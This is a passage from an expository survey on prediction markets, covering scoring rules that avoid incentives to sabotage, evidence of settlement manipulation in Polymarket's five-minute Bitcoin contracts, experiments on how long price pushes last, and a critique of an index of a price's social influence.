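*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies how to pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to do damage. Its examples of the danger are a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch, which might encourage sabotage. The paper calls a scheme that avoids this danger "principal-aligned", where the principal is the person who pays for the forecasts, and characterises all the proper scoring rules with this property.

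According to the formula for the tampering incentive, an organiser who wants to avoid a bank run needs a rule whose G never rises as a run becomes more likely. The quadratic score doesn't meet this condition, because a forecaster gains 0.42 by raising the chance of a run from 70% to 100%. But suppose the organiser adds a bonus of 2 whenever there is no run. Like the clinic's bonus for a recovery, this leaves honest reporting the best choice. That same increase in the chance of a run now lowers her expected bonus by 0.60, which is more than the 0.42 she gains. With this bonus, she can't gain by making a run more likely, whatever its initial chance.

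No fixed bonus is enough under the logarithmic score if the chance can get arbitrarily close to 100%, because the slope of G grows without limit there. A bonus also does not cancel a stake the forecaster holds elsewhere, such as a bet against the bank's shares.

Alignment is also expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, what an aligned scheme must pay relative to one that is not aligned grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. The bonus scheme suggests how this can happen. If each of 100 forecasters might be able to start a run, each needs a bonus, so the organiser pays for the same quiet week 100 times. Hanson's market avoids this because its total payment doesn't grow with the number of traders. Shi and colleagues find a similar cost when forecasters can take only certain actions or when the principal's preferences are uncertain.

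### Bitcoin bets that settle in five minutes

On 12 February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is worth more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Anyone with enough money can influence the outcome by trading Bitcoin itself just before the window closes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found strong signs that some traders did this.

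In the last ten seconds of each window, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, was about 50% higher after the launch than before it. A small push is most likely to change the result when the contract is close to even, and in those windows the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in others. About a quarter of the final price movement in these windows reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

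Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of windows (about 1,600) with the most unusual final order flow. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time in these windows when the late orders went against it. Large orders would overturn some results whatever their motive, so this figure alone doesn't prove tampering. But hedging is a poor explanation, because a nearly decided contract has little risk left to hedge, and hedgers would normally trade throughout the window instead of in one burst at the end.

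Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could trace the profits. They attributed the tampering to 821 wallets out of roughly 243,000. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even in the others, while ordinary retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. Since the researchers identified the wallets by their profits and not by direct evidence of intent, the group may include some traders who were just lucky.

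Making the settlement price harder to move seems to have worked. On 30 July 2026, about two weeks after Bloomberg reported the first version of the study, Polymarket announced that it would change how it settled the contract. It began using an average price on 7 August, and from 14 August the average covered the final 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The unusual order flow largely disappeared. The suspected wallets' profits also fell, from $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change to $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. The order flow is better evidence than the profits, because wallets chosen for past profits would tend to do worse later even if they had only been lucky, whereas no one selected the order flow for profit.

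Lengthening the window may also help. Order flow rose by only about 7% at the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, with no detectable effect on the price.

US law already requires every contract on a regulated exchange to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues report that staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, reaffirmed in 2026 that this standard covers event contracts. The standard makes the exchange responsible for choosing contracts that are hard to rig, and the five-minute contract shows that how hard a contract is to rig can depend heavily on a detail such as the settlement price. Similar products are spreading. Kalshi, another large prediction market, has listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver, and in April 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on a stock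 index.

### How long a pushed price lasts

A price pusher accepts an expected loss on her trades to gain something outside the market, such as making a candidate look popular. In Hanson's logarithmic market with *b* = $100, moving the price from a correct 50% to 55% costs her 50 cents on average, and moving it to 70% costs $8.72. The standard reassurance is that other traders will push the price back and collect the money she loses.

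*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) tested this on Manifold, where users mostly bet with a currency that they could, at the time, convert into charitable donations but not cash. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed bets that raised the price by 5 points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another, and they left the third group alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

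The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of the average push therefore remained after two months. Other traders reversed part of it, mostly in the first week.

Pushes faded faster in busier markets. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% of the gap disappeared within a week, compared with 25% overall. Pushes also faded faster when the forecasting site Metaculus had published a probability for the same question, although that difference was only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted this pattern from a model in which traders partly adjust their beliefs to the price. Deferring to the price protects individual traders from their own mistakes, but the more they trust it, the more of the push remains. If they trusted it completely, the push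 would not fade at all.

These markets were small, averaging 27 traders at the time of the push. The researchers excluded any market where a 5-point push would have cost more than $2 at the donation rate. They later repeated the experiment with 4-point pushes in 110 markets where users could exchange the currency for dollars, spending about $16 on each market. Prices again moved back only partly during the week the researchers tracked them. Larger or more heavily traded markets could well behave differently. In a racetrack betting experiment that Colin Camerer published in 1998, the effect of his bets seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes, though he had cancelled them after about 12.

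The evidence on the effect of very rich traders comes from simulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) models an election market whose traders differ in wealth, expertise and willingness to change their minds. It adds a "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest and a mistaken belief about the election. The whale could move the price only temporarily. The distortion was proportional to the whale's share of the money times the size of its mistake, and lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or followed the price.

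The concern is topical because limits on betting have loosened. PredictIt, an older US platform, capped each trader at $3,500 per market as of 2025, while Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. Smart and colleagues suggest limiting trade sizes or budgets in election markets. Their simulation supports the claim that concentrated money can distort prices, but it doesn't test whether a distorted price would change an election, because public opinion in the simulation moves at random and never responds to the market.

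### When a pushed price becomes news

If people act on the price, someone who pushes it may also change the event. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that this is most likely when the price is public and credible, its movements last, and people are trying to coordinate. On this view, the price mainly influences donors, party leaders and journalists, and rarely affects voters directly.

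The evidence is price movements that Tsang and Yang had measured in Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory in 2024. After the June debate between Biden and Trump, the price rose 11.1 points, but only 2.0 points of that remained four hours later. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it rose 10.9 points and stayed there. When Biden withdrew, it fell 3.9 points and then recovered about half of that.

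Nechepurenko interprets these movements with a "Signal Credibility Index", which multiplies measures of how persistent the price movement was, how one-sided the trading was and how widely it was spread among traders. The index is about 0.15 for the debate, 0.68 for the assassination attempt and 0.22 for the withdrawal, and Nechepurenko concludes that the second movement had the most social force. But the data didn't include how concentrated the trading was, so Nechepurenko assumed a moderate level for all three events, and judged qualitatively how one-sided the trading was.

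More importantly, the paper doesn't measure whether any donor, journalist or voter acted differently because of the price. It defines a price as socially important only if the outcome responds to it strongly enough, but it doesn't estimate that response. The price may have stayed high after the assassination attempt simply because traders thought the attempt itself had changed the election.

The index could also reward manipulation, because one-sided trading raises it and, as Nechepurenko notes, may come from a manipulator in a thin market. The adjustment for concentration helps only if the manipulator trades from a few recognisable accounts. Checking whether a price change persists isn't a reliable safeguard either, since the random pushes on Manifold were still visible after 60 days.
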